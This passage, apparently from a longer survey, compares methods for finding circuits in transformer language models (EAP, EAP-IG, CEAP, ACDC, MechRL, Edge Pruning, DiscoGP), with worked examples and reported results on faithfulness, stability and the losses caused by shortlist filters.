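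In a real model, an edge carries a list of numbers, so EAP multiplies each number's change by its own slope, or gradient, and adds up the products. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components write, so EAP can use the same gradient at that input for every edge that enters the component. It can also use the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs for every edge that leaves it. For GPT-2 small, 157 output differences and 445 input gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

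### How a flat slope hides an important edge

The estimate goes wrong when the loss is nonlinear between the clean and corrupted values. For example, a model's output might be tanh(a), which rises steeply near a = 0 and levels off just below 1. An edge sets a to 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the edge lowers the output from 0.9993 to 0. But EAP uses the slope at a = 4, which is only 0.0013, so it estimates a change of −4 × 0.0013, or about −0.005.

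EAP can also overestimate the change. If the clean value is 0 and the corrupted value is 4, the slope at the clean value is 1, so EAP predicts a change of 4, while the real change is about 1.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this error with an existing technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts and averages the gradients. Words cannot be half one thing and half another, so the method blends the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. With m steps,

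EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) × average slope at the blends 1/m, 2/m, …, m/m

The last blend is the clean prompt itself, so EAP-IG with one step is the same as EAP. If a rises in proportion to the blend in the tanh example, five steps measure the slope at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4:

| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Direct patch | −1.00 |
| EAP | −0.005 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | −0.60 |
| EAP-IG, 20 steps | −0.90 |
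| Average of the clean and corrupted slopes only | −2.00 |

Five steps give an inaccurate value but still show that the edge matters. Hanna and colleagues chose five, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. In their tests on three tasks, three steps gave similar circuits, but two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for the greater-than task. The method in the last row of the table overshoots badly here, but in their experiments it performed nearly as well as EAP-IG and clearly did worse on only one of six tasks. A search can therefore work with inaccurate scores if they rank the most important edges near the top.

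EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as its loss, which EAP cannot. EAP measures the slope of the loss on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model's predictions are compared with themselves, so the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero for every edge. EAP-IG uses blended prompts, on which the model's predictions differ from those on the clean prompt, so the slope is not zero.

### What EAP-IG measures

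EAP-IG is more accurate than EAP by some measures but not others. Hanna and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small directly and compared the results with both methods' scores. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the direct results, at above 0.8 on all six tasks, but its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the direct ranking of all the edges. EAP-IG generally did better only among the top 50 or so. They think its better performance on these top edges explains why its circuits work better, since most of the other edges hardly matter.

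Another possible reason is that a direct test changes only one edge, whereas blending the prompt moves every component towards its corrupted value at once. ACDC's validation includes an OR gate whose output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of two heads. If both fall from 1 to 0 as the prompt changes from clean to corrupted, noising either head alone does not change the gate's output, and EAP also gives both heads a score of zero because the gate is flat at the clean values. In the blended runs, x and y fall together, and the gate's output starts to drop once they are below 0.5. EAP-IG gives each head a score of −0.4 with five steps, and the score approaches −0.5 with many steps.

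EAP-IG can detect substitutes that direct noising misses. These detections count as errors when EAP-IG is scored against direct patching, although they may lead to a better circuit.

Averaging the gradients creates a different problem. In the tanh example, the activation moved evenly as the prompt changed, but real activations often move unevenly, and EAP-IG still gives every step the same weight. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. The result is known as conductance.

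For example, suppose the output is the sum of two branches. Branch A's activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the blend and from 3 to 4 in the second half, but increases above 3 don't affect the output. Branch B's activation rises evenly from 0 to 2.5, and the whole increase affects the output.

| | Real contribution | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 3 | 4 × (1 + 0)/2 = 2 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 |
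| Branch B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

EAP-IG ranks B above A, although patching A would change the output more. Wu and colleagues prove that when branches' effects simply add up, conductance always ranks the branches correctly, but EAP-IG's formula can rank them incorrectly. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, such as the inputs of an AND or OR gate.

### Turning scores into a circuit

The simplest selection rule, top-n, keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores. It considers each edge separately, so it can keep an edge that leads nowhere. Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, and four edges with these scores:

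| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.9 |
| A to output | 0.2 |
| Input to B | 0.5 |
| B to output | 0.6 |

With n = 2, the rule keeps the edge from the input to A and the edge from B to the output. A then has no connection to the output, and B receives nothing from the clean prompt. Removing these dead ends leaves an empty circuit.

Hanna and colleagues use a greedy rule that builds a connected circuit backwards from the output:

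1. Start with only the output.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, together with the component it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

In the example, this rule adds the edge from B to the output and then the edge from the input to B, completing a path. Unlike ACDC's greedy pruning, it adds edges rather than removing them, and it uses fixed scores instead of running the model to check each choice.

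The rule guarantees every component a path to the output, but not a path from the input. If the edge from the input to B scored only 0.1, the rule would add the edge from A to the output second, and neither head would receive any input. The rule can also leave out a high-scoring edge for a long time if only low-scoring edges connect it to the output.

On GPT-2 small, the connected rule produced more faithful circuits than top-n, but it could not make up for bad scores. In the subject–verb agreement task, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on. EAP's circuits with 100 and 200 edges had no complete path from input to output, so pruning removed every edge. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's were already good with about 250.

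Both rules use the absolute size of the score, so they also keep components that work against the right answer. Keeping only helpful edges would give a better-performing circuit, but Hanna and colleagues argue that it would leave out part of how the model behaves.

### Why overlap is a poor test of a method

Before EAP-IG, researchers judged EAP mainly by how many components its circuits shared with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a better test because it justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model.

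On the IOI task, the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of zero. On the greater-than task, the equivalent circuit reached only 51%. Overlap counts all components and edges equally, so missing one essential edge barely lowers it.

The same problem arises when researchers use overlap to judge whether a model handles two tasks the same way. Hanna and colleagues took the circuit for each of nine tasks and ran it on the others. Overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86 for shared components and 0.83 for shared edges), but much of the correlation came from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and near-identical ones succeeded.

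Moderate overlap was much less informative about whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming an item's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. No single score for a pair of circuits can predict both results. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it.

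Faithfulness is also an incomplete test, since a faithful circuit can still lack backup components or components that suppress the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a circuit with a complete reference could reveal such gaps, but circuits found by hand may also be incomplete. Overlap is still useful for checking whether repeated searches return the same circuit, though this doesn't show whether the circuit works.

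### When an estimate beats the direct test

Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the direct patching results. They selected connected edges by the same rule as for EAP and EAP-IG, so differences between these circuits come from the edge scores.

On the IOI task, when the methods used the logit difference, circuits from direct patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG leveled off at about 0.6. EAP-IG did not fall behind in this way with the KL divergence. On a task about gender stereotypes, direct patching had a smaller lead, and only in circuits of up to 500 edges.

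Direct patching had no clear advantage on the greater-than and capitals tasks. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 on greater-than and by at least 0.2 on capitals. On the category task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence was fully faithful at 2,000 edges. EAP reached only half that faithfulness, and direct patching also fell short of EAP-IG.

An estimate can do better than the quantity it estimates because direct patching measures each edge in the intact model, and the edges that matter most individually don't necessarily form the best circuit. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it missed heads that work against the right answer.

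ACDC tests each edge after removing others from the circuit, so it can detect changes in importance that direct patching of the intact model and fixed gradient scores both miss.

### ACDC against EAP-IG

Khadka ran ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small as baselines for a learned search policy. EAP-IG used the connected selection rule, with scores from either the logit difference or the KL divergence. The table shows the smallest circuit from each method that reached a faithfulness of 0.9, measured with the KL divergence. For EAP-IG, it shows the better of the two versions.

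| Behaviour | ACDC, edges | EAP-IG, edges | ACDC, forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 4,155 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 4,383 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 3,401 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 6,590 |
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 11,918 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 9,599 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 9,782 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 19,940 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | None within 3,000 | 7,682 |
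| Country–capital | None (best score 0.72) | 3,000 | 5,171 |

Khadka writes that ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours, but the table supports only eight. EAP-IG's circuit was slightly smaller on acronyms, and ACDC never reached the target on country–capital. EAP-IG's circuit sizes are all round numbers, presumably because Khadka tested only certain sizes, so small differences mean little. Large differences are more informative, and on five behaviours ACDC's circuit was about four to thirteen times smaller than EAP-IG's.

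ACDC needed thousands of forward passes for each behaviour. EAP-IG needs only a few forward and backward passes to score the edges, and selecting edges from those scores doesn't require running the model.

Khadka attributes EAP-IG's large circuits to a weak correlation between its scores and the edges' true effects, citing Hanna and colleagues. But Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8, along with large errors in individual scores and a poor overall ranking of the edges. The poor ranking could explain the large circuits, because the selection rule has to add many unimportant edges before it reaches the last few that the behaviour needs.

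Bayat Makou and colleagues found a much wider gap when they tested three Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. With circuits of the same size, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. The circuits the team used to set ACDC's thresholds had roughly 900 to 3,500 edges, so they were not especially small.

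Yet Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends prompts had the best average performance in the 2025 results of MIB, a benchmark for methods that find circuits. They also report that other gradient-based methods were competitive.

### How all these results could be true

The selection rule probably explains part of the failure on Pythia. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that EAP-IG keeps the top-scoring edges regardless of how they connect, which can produce fragments that don't work as a circuit. Model size alone probably isn't the cause, because when Hanna and colleagues used the connected rule on two models larger than these three, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on both. Applying the connected rule to the Pythia scores would show how much of the gap comes from selection.

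But selection can't explain everything. Khadka used the connected rule, and EAP-IG still needed far larger circuits than ACDC on most behaviours. Better selection by integer linear programming also didn't help much in the 2025 contest entry. In both cases, the problem was probably the scores themselves.

The results also depend on the metric, because a method with a middling score on logit difference can score zero on accuracy. A circuit gets a copying prompt right only if it ranks the correct token above every other token in the vocabulary. It could preserve 60% of the logit difference between the correct token and one alternative and still get every prompt wrong, because some third token ranks highest.

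Comparing circuits of equal size can also make a less efficient method look like one that fails. In Khadka's IOI results, EAP-IG needed about five times as many edges as ACDC to reach the target. If Khadka had limited both methods to 211 edges, only ACDC would have reached it. The Pythia comparison used ACDC's circuit sizes, so it may have the same problem.

The gap between EAP-IG and ACDC also depends on the task. EAP-IG nearly matched ACDC on acronyms, gendered pronouns and the greater-than task, where about a hundred edges are enough. It did much worse on syllogisms and multiple choice. An average over many tasks can hide this variation. Chen and colleagues note in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that MIB gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components, but a method can have the best average score without finding the smallest circuit for any particular behaviour.

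Khadka's experiment used only twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour, which may also have given ACDC an advantage. ACDC makes thousands of decisions during its search, so it can fit the peculiarities of those prompts more closely than a fixed ranking can. Its circuits might then need more edges to work on new prompts.

These results favour ACDC for a researcher who wants a small circuit and has only one small model and a few behaviours to explain. For large models or many behaviours, gradient scores may be the only practical option. In that case, the researcher should select edges with a rule that keeps the circuit connected, and measure the circuit's faithfulness.

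### How much the scores vary between prompts

Both kinds of search average over a sample of prompts, so variation between prompts affects both. An edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small varies by about half its mean, but Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded the mean. The gradient estimate therefore adds noise beyond the variation between prompts.

Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but slowly. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 10% of the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 25 prompts give the same precision. EAP may therefore need four times as many prompts as direct testing, which is usually worthwhile when each prompt takes so much less computation.

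Even so, small errors can change which edges are included in the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. With 100 prompts and independent errors, EAP's noise would put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time, compared with about 23% for exact scores. Swapping them would barely affect the circuit's performance, but it would lower the overlap between runs.

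Méloux and colleagues measured this instability by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the same prompts with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. They suggest, tentatively, that researchers should call a circuit stable only if at least 100 such samples give an average overlap above 0.8. Their own average of 0.561 came from eight combinations of model and task:

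| Model | Greater-than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Only one combination passes the test, and without it the average overlap falls to 0.50. That combination's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a search can easily find the same edge every time, and nearly every method in a separate comparison of scoring methods on the same model and task returned a circuit with a single edge. Khadka's smallest faithful circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small had 163 edges, so the one-edge result probably reflects how the study selected and tested circuits.

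### Tiny circuits that disagree

The choice of scoring method changed the circuits even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of gradient scoring on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median one. On the IOI task, the version that averaged only the clean and corrupted gradients produced a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.071. On the greater-than task, the overlap was 0.086 for a version of EAP-IG that took the median of the scores and used a different form of patching.

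These numbers are weak evidence that the methods found completely different mechanisms, because the circuits were tiny. The two IOI circuits had nine and six edges and shared one. The greater-than circuits had ten and 28 edges and shared three. Their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

The IOI circuits also reproduced the model's predictions poorly. Méloux and colleagues measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions, and found that it was about 0.7 for nearly all the IOI circuits in this model. When two circuits both fail to reproduce a behaviour, their disagreement is weak evidence about whether the model has more than one mechanism for it. The greater-than circuits had an error of about 0.2, so their disagreement is somewhat better evidence.

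The evidence is stronger in GPT-2 small, where two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with five and 20 edges for the IOI task. The circuits shared only one edge, an overlap of 0.042. Their errors were similar, at 0.10 and 0.11, so poor performance can't explain the disagreement. But Khadka's smallest faithful IOI circuit had 211 edges. If a five-edge circuit can nearly pass the test, the test may be too easy for passing it to distinguish a real mechanism from a fragment.

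More faithful circuits were also more stable in some of the experiments. For Llama-3.2-1B on the IOI task, the bootstrapped circuits had an average error of 0.66 and an overlap of 0.39. With newly generated sets of prompts, the error was 0.15 and the overlap was 0.86. Resampling the same prompts is unlikely to cause such a large difference in error, so the two experiments probably differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some of the instability comes from unfaithful circuits and might disappear if researchers compared only faithful ones.

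### Sources of variation other than the search

Wu and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to separate the causes of unstable results. They tested the scoring formula by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. They did this for four models and three tasks, handling each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful, so any added stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

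A better formula did not remove the differences between templates. Wu and colleagues found nearly separate groups of circuits for subject–verb agreement, but Méloux and colleagues had found an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts. These results are not directly comparable because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates, and did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

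The difference between templates matters in practice. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one sentence and patched it to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to be sparse, with most weights set to zero. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so these models may have been reusing the same parts for many tasks.

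Wu and colleagues trace another kind of variation to the faithfulness score. Because faithfulness is a ratio, it becomes extreme when the full model barely responds to the change of prompt. For example:

| | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 5.00 |

The circuit is closer to the model on prompt 2, but its faithfulness score there is much worse. In the experiments, one prompt's score was off by about 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and by about 80 with a larger circuit. Prompts with a weak effect tended to have the worst faithfulness scores but the smallest absolute differences, as in the example.

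A small circuit also has more difficulty capturing weak effects. Wu and colleagues found that when the model's response is weak, the most important edges lose much more of their contribution than the minor ones. The remaining effect is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size includes a smaller share of it.

Researchers can avoid most of the distortion by averaging the effects before dividing. For the two prompts in the table, the average of the separate faithfulness scores is 2.88, which makes the circuit's effect look almost three times as large as the model's. Dividing the circuit's total effect (0.70) by the model's (0.82) gives 0.85.

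## Searching in stages and what the first filter removes

Gradient scores take little computation and direct tests often give smaller circuits, so researchers sometimes combine them. A fast method scores every edge and keeps a shortlist, and a slower method searches only the shortlist. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it keeps. They tried this on docstring completion, where a model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone, but this comparison doesn't show which of the circuit's edges EAP had already removed.

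Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the two kinds of filtering error have very different consequences. The slower search tests and removes any unimportant component that the shortlist includes, but it never tests an important one that the shortlist leaves out.

### How one missing edge can remove a whole route

Suppose a behaviour depends on a route with three edges, and the filter keeps edges that score at least 0.1:

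| Edge | Score | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.90 | Keeps it |
| A to B | 0.02 | Drops it |
| B to output | 0.80 | Keeps it |

Only the middle edge's score is wrong. But without that edge, A is cut off from the output and B receives only corrupted information. A careful search of the shortlist will then correctly find both remaining edges useless and remove them.

An important component can get a low score because the gradient is flat, as in the tanh example, or because its effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later components, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found errors of this kind in Pythia-12B.

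### A learned policy that prunes a shortlist

For each behaviour, Khadka's MechRL scores GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges with EAP-IG and keeps the 3,000 with the largest absolute scores, discarding 91% of the graph. A policy, a neural network trained by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, then prunes this shortlist step by step.

- *State.* The policy receives a description of each edge (including its score, rank and position in the model), a description of each component, a record of which edges remain, and the circuit's current faithfulness.
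- *Actions.* It can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at once, cut every remaining edge that leaves one component, or stop. Cuts are permanent.
- *Reward.* Each action earns the change it causes in the circuit's value. If k is the number of edges left, f the faithfulness and τ the target, then

  value = (1 − k/3,000) − 5 × max(0, τ − f)

Cutting 30 edges adds 0.01 to the value, and each 0.002 by which faithfulness falls below the target subtracts 0.01. The policy therefore gains from cutting 30 edges only if the cut adds less than 0.002 to that shortfall.

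Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, and then applied it to seven others. Its circuits were usually larger than ACDC's, but it needed no new search procedure for each behaviour. The policy runs sixteen times and Khadka keeps the most faithful circuit, so one run can avoid a bad cut that another makes. But all sixteen runs start from the same 3,000 edges, so none of them can restore an edge the filter wrongly removed.

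### The ceiling and the target

Khadka measured the faithfulness of each shortlist before pruning and called this the ceiling. It was 0.93 to 0.99 for the IOI variants, 0.95 to 0.98 for greater-than, 0.85 to 0.92 for docstring completion, and 0.92 to 1.00 across the seven other behaviours.

Khadka therefore set each target relative to the ceiling, and in the reported training settings the target equaled the ceiling. A single target would have been unfair. With a target of 0.9, a docstring variant with a ceiling of 0.85 would have started with a penalty of 0.25 and might never have eliminated it. On the gendered pronoun task, where the ceiling was 1.00, the score could have fallen by a tenth without any penalty.

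This makes the training workable, but the reward then excludes any losses from filtering. A policy that keeps a docstring circuit at 0.85 fully meets its target, even though the circuit falls well short of the original model.

The ceiling is a useful baseline, but a circuit drawn from the shortlist can exceed it because removing edges sometimes improves faithfulness. Khadka describes the ceiling as the most that any such circuit can reach, yet on the opposite-syllogism task the ceiling was 0.92 and the policy's 700-edge circuit scored 0.94. Some of the shortlisted edges were probably pushing the output away from the full model's.

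ACDC's docstring circuit suggests that the filter discarded something useful. The circuit scored 0.94, above the range for the complete shortlists, and ACDC used far more forward passes than 3,000 candidates would need, so it must have searched the full graph. Comparing the circuit's edges with the shortlist would show how many of them the filter had dropped. But searching the full graph doesn't guarantee a better result. On the country–capital task, ACDC never reached the target, while the shortlist scored 0.92.

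The reported ceilings also leave out the filter's worst case. Khadka excluded induction because a faithful circuit was possible only when the shortlist had about 16,000 edges, half the graph, too many for the policy to handle.

### Important edges with low ranks

Khadka checked whether the policy merely copied the ranking by comparing each of its circuits with one made from the same number of top-scoring edges. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful as the comparison circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked too low to appear in the comparison circuit, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

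Part of this difference may come from how the comparison circuits were built. Selecting only the top-scoring edges can leave dead ends, so some of the policy's lower-ranked edges may matter because they complete a route. Deleting a third or more of almost any circuit would also damage it. A stronger control would be to delete the same number of higher-ranked edges and compare the damage.

The result shows that a low rank within the shortlist is weak evidence that an edge is useless. All the edges that the policy recovered came from the top 3,000, so the experiment did not test the other 29,491. But there is no reason to think the scores become reliable at rank 3,000, so if edges at rank 2,000 can matter, some at rank 4,000 probably can too.

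A high ceiling does not rule this out, because a shortlist that keeps only one of two substitutes can still have a faithfulness of 1.00.

### A looser filter before edge pruning

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined EAP with Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method. They set EAP's threshold very low, so that it would remove only the edges that looked least important, and left most of the selection to Edge Pruning. They tested the hybrid on IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed in every final circuit:

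| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning. Its accuracy and logit difference were slightly lower and its KL divergence was slightly better, but these differences are small enough that they could reverse in another run.

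The looser filter also affected which heads survived. In the IOI circuit, four S-inhibition heads stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. EAP gives the S-inhibition heads low scores because they work only through other heads, and it lost some of them when used alone to remove 94% of the edges. The hybrid kept all four. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the loose threshold, but they did not tune it or test other tasks, so it is unclear how loose a filter needs to be.

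It is also unclear whether their filter removes edges permanently. In the main description, EAP masks the low-scoring edges before Edge Pruning begins. An appendix instead describes using the scores to set the starting positions of Edge Pruning's switches. In that version, a low-scoring edge would start at a disadvantage, but training could still switch it back on.

### Losses at both stages

In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) ran the same slow search with and without a filter, so we can count the losses at each stage. Their filter uses weights and activations to remove 56% of attention heads on average. Automated path patching then searches only the remaining heads, which reduces computation by 60–93%. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages they report. Performance is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit restores.

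| Model and task | Heads found without the filter | Of these, kept by the filter | Of these, in the final circuit | Performance without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 | 19 | 18 | 97%, 82% |
| GPT-2 small, induction | 22 | 20 | 15 | 93%, 90% |
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 | 103 | 92 | 93%, 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greater-than | 34 | 23 | 23 | 79%, 79% |

Andersen and colleagues note that the filter limits how many of the original heads the final circuit can recover. In the induction result, the filter removed only two of the 22 heads, but path patching then missed five of the remaining 20.

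Path patching could miss these heads because it works backwards, finding early heads through their effects on later ones. If the filter removes a later head, the search may never look for the heads that feed it. The threshold for including a head also depends on the average and spread of the measured effects, which change when the filter removes candidates. Some of the difference may also come from the team's settings, since they generally selected the smallest circuit that restored at least 75% of performance.

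Losing heads did not always reduce performance. On the greater-than task, the filtered search lost a third of the original heads, but its circuit performed just as well because it included 39 others. The performance score did not reflect that the filter had led the search to a different circuit.

### Is agreement with human analysts independent evidence?

Khadka also checked whether the policy's circuits contained components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. The circuits included all the named components for four of the six behaviours, 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement, and 7 of 8 for acronyms. Khadka argues that this is an external check, because people found those components without using MechRL's reward.

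But the researchers who found the circuits by hand had also mostly searched by patching, the procedure that Conmy and colleagues automated. On IOI, Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads only because path patching had already led them to the name movers, and they did not search the MLPs. If patching tends to underrate a component, the hand-found circuit and the automated one could both omit it and still agree.

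The human analysis did include other kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues examined where heads attend, and used the model's weights to test whether the name movers copy names. They also predicted that mentioning the other name twice would confuse the model, and its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. These checks make it more likely that the named heads do what the team described, so recovering them is good evidence that the filter kept some real parts of the mechanism. It is weak evidence about whether anything is missing, because the team mostly ran these checks on heads they had already found by patching.

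The check may also be too easy. If a single edge is enough for a component to count as recovered, large circuits will pass by chance. The smallest circuit in this comparison had 480 edges. A random set of that many edges from the full graph would touch each attention head about six times on average and miss any given head only about 0.2% of the time. Khadka showed that random circuits of the same size are unfaithful, but a fair comparison would also require counting how many named components they contain.

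Disagreement with the human circuit is ambiguous too. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), three gradient-based methods fully restored the IOI behaviour in a patching test but recovered only 60–67% of the named heads. The methods may have missed part of the mechanism or found another set of heads that works.

Models with known circuits avoid this problem. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow chosen algorithms. During training, they swapped values between inputs and rewarded each model when the chosen components had the predicted effects and all other components had none. Researchers can use these models to count the true edges that a filter drops. EAP performed poorly on this benchmark, while EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, so the choice of filter probably matters. The models may still make filters look safer than they are, because the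 training discourages the backup components that occur in GPT-2 small.

### Measuring what the filter loses

In an ordinary model, researchers can widen the filter and repeat the whole search. For MechRL, they could compare shortlists of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 edges, with several runs at each size to separate the filter's effect from random variation. If the wider shortlists lead to better circuits of the same size, and those circuits use edges that the original filter removed, that filter was too strict. Khadka measured how the ceiling changes with the size of the shortlist, but that alone doesn't show whether the final circuit would change.

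Another test would restore the discarded edges in batches. Batches of 300 would cover all 29,491 edges in 99 tests. Testing a random sample one edge at a time could easily miss rare losses. If 300 random edges all turned out to be useless, a researcher could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discarded edges matter, but 1% is 295 edges, more than ACDC's entire IOI circuit. Researchers should repeat the batch test with different groupings, because helpful and harmful edges in the same batch can cancel out.

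They should also restore the edges before the slower search begins. In the example with A and B, adding the missing edge to the finished circuit would do nothing, because the search has already removed the edges on either side of it.

Kramár and colleagues developed a related test for individual components. They patch random subsets of the discarded components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with the average for subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the filter missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can overlook components that substitute for one another.

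The choice of score matters in all these tests. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size from four search methods. In 13–24% of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence, reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. A comparison of filters should therefore also check how often each circuit gives the same answer as the model on new prompts.

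Researchers can also use some of their direct tests to improve the filter. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested a sample of components from every part of the ranking and used the typical error in their scores to correct the scores of untested components. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with testing only the highest-ranked components for the same amount of time.

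A filter could also keep edges whose scores are low but unreliable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate reliability from how quickly the gradient changes. They divide the resulting correction by the original estimate, and a ratio near 1 or above means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the earlier tanh example, the ratio is about 4, so the method would flag the edge. The correction moves the estimate only from −0.005 to −0.027, while the true effect is −1.00, so a filter using the corrected score might still drop the edge. Testing flagged edges directly would catch the error.

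## Masks learned by gradient descent from different starting points

Gradient descent adjusts the mask values for all edges together, so researchers don't have to choose an order for testing them. Any edge can be removed or restored until training ends, whereas filters and greedy searches remove edges permanently, often before testing the alternatives. The final mask depends on the initial mask values, random noise during training, and the loss function.

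### A switch for every edge

Gradient descent needs a slope, and a switch that is either on or off doesn't have one. Edge Pruning, the method from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore lets each switch z take any value from 0 to 1 and blends two runs of the model:

value on the edge = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

When an edge's switch z is 0.7, an edge with a clean value of 2.0 and a corrupted value of 1.0 carries 1.7. An edge must end up either in the circuit or out of it, so the method pushes the switches towards 0 or 1. At each training step it adds random noise to every switch, stretches the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many switches land on exactly 0 or 1. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pulls the share of removed edges towards a target that rises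 during training. At the end, switches above a threshold such as 0.5 stay on.

It was hard to reach small circuits by training only one switch per edge. The method therefore adds a second set of switches, one per component, and an edge is on only if both its own switch and its source component's switch are on. Training can then remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once by turning off that component's switch.

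DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, present as an alternative, normally sets removed edges to zero instead of a corrupted value. It also runs the model with switches that are fully on or off. Each edge has an adjustable number l, and random noise (a "Gumbel-sigmoid") turns the switch on with probability

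σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

An l of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. To calculate gradients, DiscoGP pretends that each on-or-off draw was a smooth value between 0 and 1. Its loss has three parts:

loss = fidelity + λs × sparsity + λc × completeness

- *Fidelity* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer.
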